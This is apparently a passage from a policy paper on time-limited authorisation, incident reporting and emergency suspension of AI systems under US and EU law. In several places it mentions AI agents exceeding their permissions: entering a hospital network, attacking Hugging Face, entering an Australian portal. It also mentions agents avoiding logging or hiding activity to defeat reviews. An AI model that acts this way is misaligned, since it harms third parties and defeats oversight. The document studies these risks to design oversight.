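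Reactor owners meet their deadlines, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can punish them for missing one. The 40-year licence term was chosen for financial and antitrust reasons and has little to do with how long a reactor lasts. At renewal, the commission mainly checks whether the owner can manage the ageing of parts such as the reactor vessel, and leaves most other questions to its continuous inspections. It has renewed the licences of most American reactors and has not refused one on safety grounds. That could mean its reviews are lax, but owners also close plants that would cost too much to bring up to standard, so the commission never rules on them.

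The commission's review of a renewal application can run past the licence's end date. The first licence for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, was due to end in September 2013. The owner had applied for renewal in 2007, so the reactor could lawfully keep running during the review. The commission renewed the licence in 2018, and the reactor closed two years later.

Conditional drug approval seems closer to the AI case, because the regulator allows use before the evidence is complete. The company must finish its studies and apply each year to keep the approval. The European Medicines Agency reported in 2017 that 30 medicines had received such approvals in the scheme's first ten years. Eleven had moved to full approval, after four years on average, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none.

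Regulators have since refused some renewals. In September 2023 the agency's experts recommended against renewing Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, because a further study had not confirmed that it worked. The European Commission ended the approval in March 2025. In the United States, accelerated approval rests on similarly early evidence but has no expiry date. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market until April 2023, about four years after a large trial found no benefit. Two drugs are too few to prove that expiry speeds up withdrawal, but Translarna's maker had to win its renewal, whereas American regulators had to bring a case to remove Makena.

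### Continuous authorisation

Federal agencies have begun to replace the three-year review. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, reports complaints that the authorisation process is slow, duplicative and ineffective, and calls it a major barrier to getting advanced commercial technology to the armed forces. Running the process better would address some of these complaints, but agencies would still review each system only once every three years.

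CMS's *Ongoing Authorization (OA)* describes the alternative used at the agency that runs Medicare. A system can join if it has at least six months left on an ordinary authorisation and has had a security assessment in the past year, among other conditions. Dashboards then track its unpatched flaws and settings every day. If the risks grow, officials move the system from green to yellow, then red, then black, when they revoke its authorisation and retire it. At the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, GSA's *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program* also requires a new authorisation after a significant change or a damaging security breach.

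The Pentagon is moving the same way. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the department has replaced its old framework with a model built on continuous monitoring. Under DOD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a watch officer decides whether to disconnect a high-risk system. A watch officer could act on the day the cyber agent strays into a hospital's network, rather than waiting for the next periodic review.

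However, continuous authorisation lets a system keep running by default, because it loses permission only when an official takes it away. CMS leaves each escalation to its leaders' discretion. It also measures how secure a system is, so a cyber agent could have every patch installed and still attack the wrong targets. Monitoring an agent would need measures of its behaviour, such as how often it exceeded its permissions, tried to avoid logging or ignored an operator's order. Even then, monitoring works better alongside an expiry date than in place of one, because a legislature can't rely on the agency to revoke its own permission.

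### The review load

Short terms are useful only if there are enough specialists to do the reviews. Forty authorised systems on 90-day terms need about 160 renewals a year. If each renewal takes five specialists six weeks (30 person-weeks), the reviews would occupy around 110 people working 44 weeks a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies that test frontier models, put its technical staff at more than 100 in 2025, so renewals alone would occupy nearly all of them.

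Reviewing the same 40 systems on one-year terms would require about 27 people. This estimate assumes that each review takes 30 person-weeks, but 90-day terms would require four times as much work as one-year terms however long a review takes.

Preparation time also limits how short an authorisation can be. The State Department OIG notes that work on a renewal typically starts four to six months before the existing authorisation ends. With that lead time, the agency would have to start renewing a 90-day authorisation before receiving it.

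Overloaded reviewers tend to hand the work back to the people they are supposed to check. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the independent assessors at the Department of Veterans Affairs could cover only a small portion of the systems due for authorisation review in a year. Staff who were not independent of the systems did other assessments. The department replied that federal standards do not require an independent evaluation of every security control. The auditors accepted that it could tailor its reviews to risk, but found no evidence that it had used risk to decide where to focus its independent assessors.

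A regulator of companies would also have trouble keeping its questions up to date. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get White House approval before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions. A licensing agency would need new approvals whenever it updated its safety requirements. The two public comment periods for an approval normally take 90 days alone, so if authorisations lasted 90 days, a new question would miss at least one round of renewals. Congress could exempt the regulator, as it already exempts intelligence activities.

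For the cyber agent, a first term of six months followed by yearly renewals would be more realistic, with an earlier review after any of the listed changes. Forty systems would then need about 40 scheduled renewals a year, which would occupy about 27 people. That is no more than one-year terms throughout would require, because a new system would come up for renewal only once in its first 12 months. The early reviews would add to this workload.

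### What a renewal should have to show

The agency should have to prove its case at renewal, because it holds the logs and chose to run the agent. If the burden fell on the committee, the agency could win by providing too little information for anyone to object. The committee or its assessors would need four kinds of evidence:

- every serious incident and near miss, including those that operators caught in time;
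- every change to the model, tools, permissions, users and targets since the last approval;
- fresh tests of the system as it now runs, by people who do not work for the programme;
- monitoring results, including the periods when monitoring failed.

A clean record is only limited evidence that an agent's failure rate is low. Suppose the agent carried out 400 operations without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^400, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.75%. At that rate, 1,600 operations in the following year would produce about 12 serious failures. The calculation assumes that the operations are alike and that the agency notices every failure, including any the agent tries to hide.

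Fresh tests therefore matter even when nothing has gone wrong, and they should include attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions. But repeating every test each year would waste scarce staff time. As with reactors, the renewal can focus on what everyday monitoring covers badly. For an agent, that probably means rare situations and new combinations of tools.

A company deserves more protection, since a refusal could destroy a lawful business. The law could presume renewal if the company reports no significant change, passes the current tests and has dealt with its incidents. The regulator would then have to give reasons for refusing. If the company adds a new feature, it would still have to prove that the model is safe enough with that feature, because only the company could have tested the feature in advance.

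### Users who depend on the system

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely and complete application for renewal. This is fair to a company that has applied properly and on time, but if reviews take a year, a company that applies just before its six-month licence ends can operate for almost 18 months in total. A legislature that wants a firm end date for AI licences has to override this rule expressly and give the regulator enough staff to decide on time.

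A firm date transfers the risk to customers, who already get little warning when providers withdraw models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that the notice providers promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months. Mistral gave three months' notice for one model instead of the promised six. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for a version of GPT-4.1, also less than its stated policy promises, and did not explain why.

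A company with a 90-day licence could not honestly promise its customers six months of service. The regulator could decide on renewal well before the licence ends, but the evidence would then be older when the new term began. If it decided six months before the end of a one-year term, it would have evidence from only the first six months of use.

If renewal is refused, part of the service could end later than the rest. When the European Commission ended its approval of the drug Translarna, it pointed to provisions that let individual countries keep supplying it to patients. Similarly, when an AI licence expires, the provider could have to stop taking new customers at once but give existing ones 60 days to move ordinary work such as translation or bookkeeping. Functions that caused the refusal, such as finding ways into other people's computers, would stop immediately.

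### Certificates and chips that expire

Technology could help enforce an expiry date that officials may ignore on paper. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate for each use of a high-risk system in a particular place and field. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would have to reach the required level on all five, so good performance could not make up for a missing off-switch. The certificate would list the permitted use, conditions and expiry date. Hospitals, insurers and infrastructure operators could check it by computer and refuse a system whose certificate had lapsed or been revoked.

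Saparning expects insurers to be the main enforcers, because few companies would run a dangerous system without cover. This could work for a hospital, but it would have little effect on the intelligence agency, since the federal government generally bears its own losses and the agent's foreign victims can seldom sue.

The proposal does not say how long a certificate should last and reports no trial. It also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires a system to score at or above the threshold to pass, so read literally, a more dangerous system is more likely to pass. Saparning presumably means that higher scores are safer. The certificate would also carry a hash of the evidence, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Saparning expects this to expose fake audits, but an audit that was already false when filed would still match its hash.

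Other researchers would enforce the expiry date in hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes a security module on an AI chip that checks for an up-to-date operating licence and blocks full use of the chip without one. If a regulator issued 30-day licences, it could disable a chip within a month by not renewing its licence. Expiry would reliably take effect without further action, and the agency could not renew the licence itself.

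But the licence covers the chip, and the same chip can run both the cyber agent and a payroll program. Refusing the licence would stop both, unless the chip could also identify the model, which is much harder. The agency could also move the agent to older chips without the module, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep expired systems running, and a fault in the licensing service could shut down hospitals along with the agent. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a way in.

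For the agency's agent, login credentials controlled by an outside party would be cheaper and more precise than chip licences. Chip licences make more sense against someone who has copied the model and does not intend to ask permission.

### Whether expiry prompts a real review

A sunset clause ends a law or a public body on a set date and is supposed to force legislators to reconsider it. Richard Kearney (1990) found that 36 American states had adopted sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time and money and seldom led to the closure of an important agency. Texas kept its law and gave the reviews to a commission with permanent staff. The commission normally examines each agency every 12 years, and legislators have abolished or merged dozens of agencies as a result.

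Sunsets have a worse record in national security law. Emily Berman (2013) argued that those in counterterrorism laws seldom led to serious reconsideration. In 2006, for example, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. But three other surveillance provisions lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on new terms.

These studies count laws and agencies, which usually change slowly, so they may understate how much there is to review in an AI system after a year. But they give no reason to think that an expiry date alone produces a review. Texas reviewers had staff, a timetable and a report to deliver before the vote. A law for autonomous agents could similarly require legislators to receive an independent assessment before voting on renewal, with the authorisation ending if the assessment never arrived.

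### Investment and large firms

Applying expiry to companies would need a new statute. Perez notes that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Opponents of such a statute argue that nobody will spend billions on a model that the government might switch off in 90 days, and that customers will not build their businesses on it.

Frequent renewals would hurt small firms most because a review costs much the same whatever the company's size. If each renewal cost $2 million, four a year would take 16% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.04% at one earning $20 billion. Large firms can also afford lobbyists. Rebecca Kysar (2006) argued that temporary tax provisions let legislators repeatedly extract contributions from the people who benefit, and AI licences that needed a vote in Congress would create the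 same temptation.

The investment argument is strong against 90-day terms but much weaker against yearly ones. Reactor owners need decades to recover their costs, but AI models have short commercial lives. The version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI is withdrawing dates from April 2025 and will shut down in January 2027, after 21 months, so it would have needed one renewal under yearly licences. Investors can also plan for a predictable test more easily than for a sudden order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

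The cost to small firms is a stronger objection. Exempting firms with low revenue would help, but it would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, and letting companies that use the same model rely on one set of tests, would reduce the cost while still covering such laboratories. An agency should decide company renewals under criteria that Congress has set in advance, so that legislators have fewer chances to trade a licence for a favour.

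## Commercial release: advance notice, permission and incident reports

No American company needs a licence to release an AI model, so for now its duties at release are mostly to disclose information. When the company that built the intelligence agency's cyber agent sells the same model to customers, the law determines whom the company must tell about the release and about any harm the model later causes. The company nearly always reports to an executive agency or publishes the information on its website. A legislature usually gets a summary long afterwards, if anything.

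| Law or bill | Before or at release | After an incident | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will | Report to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
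| California SB 53 | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols | Tell the state within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
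| Executive Order 14,409 | Give the government up to 30 days' access, voluntarily | No duty | None | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal testing | No separate duty | At least $1 million a day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | Tell the Under Secretary of Commerce; the sponsors' summary gives no deadline | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill |

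Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists it with the California and New York laws that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, was meant to displace.

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of that turnover. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report that arrived 30 days late could cost the company $30 million.

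### Notice before release

The European notice comes earliest. A developer that has booked chips for a very large training run knows before the run starts that the model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can therefore hear of a model months before customers do. It can ask for documents or run its own tests, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply to its notice.

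The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company can therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time, which informs the public but gives officials no time to object before the release. The FRONTIER Act would also allow this.

What the California report must contain depends on the developer's size. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller one need only give its web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A reader could not learn from those items whether the model can hack a power company. The statute also forbids materially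 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the longer reports somewhat more credible.

Every three months, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally. A developer may instead set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The statute does not specify who decides whether a schedule is reasonable.

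### Thirty days of voluntary access

In June 2026 President Trump ordered several departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for the government to examine some models before their release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners.

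Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would fit the framework. The period runs before the limited release to partners such as banks or utilities, which may come well before the public release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or provide for notice to Congress at any stage. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

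The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer can decline to take part, and that the criteria may prove too narrow or the review too short. The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had similar limits, as they did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public.

In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models. Later that month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest by Perez's account. The request rested only on voluntary agreements, and the government obtained the delay without a statute, published criteria or a hearing. Press reports date the request to 26 June at the latest and the release to 9 July, about two weeks later.

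### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme and supplied the material the department asked for, which could include code, training data and model weights.

However, the ban applies only to developers who don't take part in the testing, and the bill sets no standard that a model has to meet. Read literally, it would let a developer who had cooperated release a model that had done badly in every test. The department would know about the danger but would need some other law to act on it. The department would have about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the test results, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

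Nobody yet knows what score should disqualify a model, and this order of events would give legislators a year of results to help them choose one. But a company could legally release the most dangerous model of that year.

### Whether companies should need permission

The best reason for requiring permission is that some releases are irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the company nor a court can get the copies back. A report published on the same day can't prevent this. Requiring permission also means the developer must test for untested risks before anyone uses the model, whereas under a reporting law an official must find the evidence after millions of people have started using it.

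Drug regulation offers evidence both for and against requiring permission before release. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Germany. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to malformed limbs in thousands of babies, few of them in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, in addition to proving that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half, although other researchers have disputed how much of the fall it caused.

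The disadvantage of delaying an AI release depends on how long the delay lasts. The outgoing version of GPT-4.1 will have been on sale for 21 months when it is withdrawn. A 30-day wait would have taken up about 5% of that time, and a six-month wait nearly 30%. If AI capability doubles every four months, a foreign rival that did not have to wait would become about 19% more capable in 30 days and 2.8 times as capable in six months.

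Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports safety rules, told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against them. That objection is reasonable against a six-month review but weak against a 30-day one. A permission rule would make Chinese companies wait too before selling their models to American customers, but it could do little about Chinese models that Americans download for free.

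Delay can also make a released model less safe. If every altered version needed new permission, a company might have to wait to fix a known flaw, like the one in Fable 5, while officials reviewed the repair.

Review also creates a risk of leaks, because reviewers need access to material that thieves want. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers, even under the voluntary order. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the government could hold the weights themselves. Officials could reduce this risk by testing a model on the developer's own computers, as long as the developer could not see or influence the tests.

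An official who can withhold permission can also use it for political favour, delaying a company because its chief executive criticised the president and finding a technical reason to do so. Presidents do take an interest in individual companies. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump directly lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. Members of Congress are also questioning how the Commerce Department, which would administer the FRONTIER Act, has policed chip exports.

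But the June order against Anthropic shows that officials can block a model without a permission law. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company with a strong reason to oppose a permission requirement might still prefer a statute with criteria, a deadline and judicial review to an unpublished order. Whether a permission law would worsen favouritism depends mostly on how much discretion it leaves officials.

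A waiting period offers a compromise. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. The merger can then go ahead unless officials go to court to stop it. A law on frontier models could apply the same default rule. A company would notify the regulator 30 days before releasing a new model on its own servers, where it could still withdraw the model, and perhaps 90 days before publishing weights. Repairs to an existing model would be exempt. The regulator would get time to test, but could not keep a product off the market simply by being slow.

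The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so requiring permission or a waiting period before release would not have prevented it. A rule on testing conditions would have been more relevant.

### What a legislature can vote on

Congress should not reserve decisions about commercial releases for itself, although O'Keefe proposes that it do so for some government uses of AI, because it acts too slowly. If five companies each released six significant models a year, both houses would have to vote on 30 releases, more than one a fortnight. Saxena reports that eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the floor by 17 September. By contrast, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 and restored worldwide access in 19 days.

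To vote sensibly on the return of Fable 5, members would also have had to judge whether Anthropic's new filter blocked the known bypass and how many harmless requests it blocked. Few could have done so, and most would have relied on officials, the company or its competitors. Members could also trade their votes for favours, as with licence renewals.

American arms sales show what happens when a legislature receives notice of individual transactions. The president must tell Congress about major sales, generally 30 days ahead, or 15 for close allies. Congress can stop a sale by joint resolution, but as of 2025 it had never done so. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

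Congress has had more success reviewing general rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies send their new regulations to Congress, which has overturned dozens of them. That record somewhat overstates the advantage of reviewing rules, because most of those votes came just after an election, when a new president was willing to sign the repeal of his predecessor's regulations. A president who has just proposed an arms sale has no such reason to sign a resolution blocking it. Still, a rule applies to everyone in the same position, so members can debate it without deciding what happens to one particular company.

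A legislature can therefore vote on which class of model needs notice, how long the wait should be, what kinds of test are compulsory and whether companies may publish the weights of the most capable models. It can also keep control of later changes. When the European Commission changes the computing threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. From January 2027, California's technology department will recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and the legislature can then decide whether to amend the statute.

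### What counts as an incident

How well a reporting law works once a model is in use depends on how it defines an incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes incident reports as a way for governments to intervene before an incident escalates into a catastrophe. California's definition serves that purpose badly because it covers loss of control of a model, and unauthorised access to its weights, only when they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury.

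No one has reported any injuries from the July attack on Hugging Face. Without an injury, California would count the attack as an incident only if the agents used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls, if this showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could dispute whether each condition was met. It designed the test to measure hacking, which is not quite the same as provoking the agents to deceive their developer.

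The FRONTIER Act's definition is better because it drops the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights. The bill was introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the summary lists only the Under Secretary and state attorneys general who opt in as recipients of incident reports, and does not mention publishing them.

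*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit over the attack that California filed against the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety. The paper's description of the suit does not mention a late incident report.

### When the clock starts

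Two incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest that when the deadline for reporting incidents starts matters more than how long it is, though legislators have argued mainly about its length. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, allowed 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* treats as one of the concessions that followed.

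On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The second incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

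| | Australian portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Incident began | 18 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI discovered its agents' part | Between 1 and 31 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI gave notice | 10 September | 21 July |
| Start to discovery | 44 to 74 days | 9 days |
| Discovery to notice | 10 to 40 days | 1 day |
| Start to notice | 84 days | 10 days |
| Latest notice under a 72-hour clock from discovery | Between 4 August and 3 September | 23 July |

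If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovering the agent's entry into the Australian portal, the notice would have come 7 to 37 days earlier, but still 47 to 77 days after the entry. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because OpenAI gave notice on 10 September and would have met that deadline if it learned of the entry on or after 26 August.

The 72-hour deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement two days before the deadline would have expired, and by then Hugging Face had known about the intrusion for at least five days. If the 72 hours had started with the attack itself, they would have ended on 14 July, when OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report, and a company can meet a deadline like that only by luck.

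A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that checks its agents' records every night will have to file far more reports, and sooner, than one that checks every quarter. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly addressed this by also starting the 72-hour deadline when a developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. An engineer who had seen suspicious records could not then delay the deadline by waiting for a formal conclusion, but records that no engineer had opened still would not start it.

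The law therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. It could require them to keep records of what their agents do on outside networks and review those records within, say, seven days. The 72 hours would start at discovery or at the end of the review period, whichever came first, unless a competent review would have missed the incident. For the Australian entry of 18 June, the deadline would have been 28 June, 74 days before the actual notice. Honest developers would need the exception because agents that hide their activity could defeat the review.

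Victims sometimes learn of an incident before the developer does, so their reports can also help. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports, may ignore the public's. A regulator could instead forward a credible victim's report to every frontier developer and require each to say within 48 hours whether its agents were involved. If the regulator had done this on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 19 July, only one day before it found the connection by itself. The gain would have been larger with a developer that wasn't already searching. However, the regulator would have had no report to forward if the Australian government had not noticed the entry.

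Who receives a report matters as much as how quickly it is sent. None of the American laws and bills in the table names a foreign government as the recipient of an ordinary incident report. OpenAI could have reported promptly to an office in Sacramento or Washington without telling the Australian government. A developer should have to warn the owner of any system its agent enters, wherever the owner is, without waiting to complete the regulator's form. The law would need an exception for lawful secret operations by a government agency that is the developer's customer, and the agency would then have to notify its oversight committee.

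### What reaches legislators after an incident

California's legislators will receive their first summary of incidents in January 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, and will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. An incident that a developer reported in January 2026 could therefore reach the legislature a year later as part of a total. If eight of 12 reports came from one developer, legislators could not tell from the summary whether the problem was with the law or with that company. State officials may also send the legislature individual reports, but they don't have to.

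The FRONTIER Act would give Congress the text of emergency orders, regular reports on their use, and a yearly study of the market for outside assessors. The sponsors' summary includes no requirement to report to Congress on ordinary releases or incidents. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House that will respond to incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and government. This may work well when those contacts are willing to share information. A legal requirement to send the relevant committees a confidential copy of each report of a serious incident within 30 days would be more dependable, and would still leave decisions about individual products to the regulator.

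### The federal bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might get a floor vote in December. Trahan's rewrite, which may go ahead without him, would expand incident reporting and reverse the approach to state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), her outline of 19 November would override only state laws that are less protective. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

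Somebody would then have to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but a law with a longer deadline and a wider definition of an incident might bring in more useful reports. The dispute matters to companies because they would otherwise have to file the same report in several formats. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the trade group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of filing incident reports.

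Other proposals are less advanced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would make developers promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards, even if no one was hurt. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which is separate from the House draft of the same name, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models.

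Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses with the present Congress, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce from January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and both majorities are well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Reporting duties already have Republican co-sponsors. Compulsory permission also has some Republican support, including Hawley's, but a bill imposing it would need the signature of the president, whose own order disclaims compulsory permission.

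## Emergency orders and how they differ from commercial release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would not need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model as soon as the next day. The suspension would be an emergency order, which takes effect before the usual procedure is complete. The Act treats release and suspension differently on almost every point.

| | Ordinary release | Emergency order |
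|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The Commerce Secretary |
| Evidence | The company's own published report | A preliminary determination of danger at first, a written finding later |
| Hearing | None | Before the order if there is time, otherwise afterwards |
| Duration | No end date | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
| Notice to Congress | None | A copy of the order within three days |
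| Cost of a mistake | A dangerous model reaches the public | Customers lose a safe product |

A mistaken suspension costs more each day it lasts, so keeping a suspension in place should require stronger evidence over time. Suppose a suspension costs a company and its customers $20 million a day and is certain to prevent a harm that would cause $1 billion in damage, about the smallest amount that the Act treats as catastrophic. A 45-day suspension costs $900 million, so it is worthwhile only if the harm was at least 90% likely. A two-day suspension costs $40 million, so a 4% chance is enough. Against a $50 billion disaster, even the 45-day suspension is worthwhile at a probability of about 2%. These figures leave out deaths, but they show why a law can allow a stop of a few days on thin evidence and should require much more evidence for one of several weeks.

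### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill divides the power to issue emergency orders into two stages. In the first, the Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger leaves no time. In that case, the chance to fix the problem comes promptly after the order.

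The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the deaths or damage could be years away. Drafters who want to cover only real emergencies could require that the harm be likely before the ordinary procedure could finish.

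Each order must name the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger, set a timeline for compliance and list the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger itself, the order must explain how. The Secretary can limit the restrictions to certain uses, certain customers or versions without a particular safeguard, so a model that is dangerous only as a hacking tool could still be used to translate documents. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

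The rules on technical evidence are weaker. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the department has already published methods relevant to the question. A Secretary who never publishes methods would therefore never have to prepare an assessment. Provisional orders do not require one.

The table below gives the latest day for each step and the corresponding dates for an order served on 12 June 2026, the day the government acted against Anthropic.

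| Step | Latest day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The developer receives the provisional order | 0 | 12 June |
| Congress receives a copy | 3 | 15 June |
| The developer applies for a hearing | 10 | 22 June |
| The Secretary rules on the application | 40 | 22 July |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 | 27 July |
| A final order lapses, if issued at the last moment | 135 | 25 October |

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the Secretary rules on day 40 and has five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary can't issue it before the ruling or after the provisional order has lapsed. Ruling earlier adds at most two days, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the ruling. If the developer applied on day 1 and the Secretary took 30 days to rule, the provisional order would lapse on day 38. The Secretary has the most time when the developer doesn't apply for a hearing,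 because the Secretary can then issue a final order at any time between day 10 and day 45.

Five days is enough if the department drafts its finding during the hearing. But if the ruling came on day 46, the provisional order would already have lapsed and a final order could not follow. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different. Section 8 is also the only power under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After a one-day delay, therefore, no federal official could restrict the model on that ground, even though the department had already identified the danger.

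Under the Act, the prohibition has an expiry date, so the model returns to service if officials are slow. This stops a Secretary from keeping a company closed just by delaying its hearing, but it also gives the developer a reason to cause delay, for instance by filing thousands of pages the day before the hearing. One remedy would be to let a federal judge extend a provisional order once, by up to 14 days, if the department showed that it needed the time.

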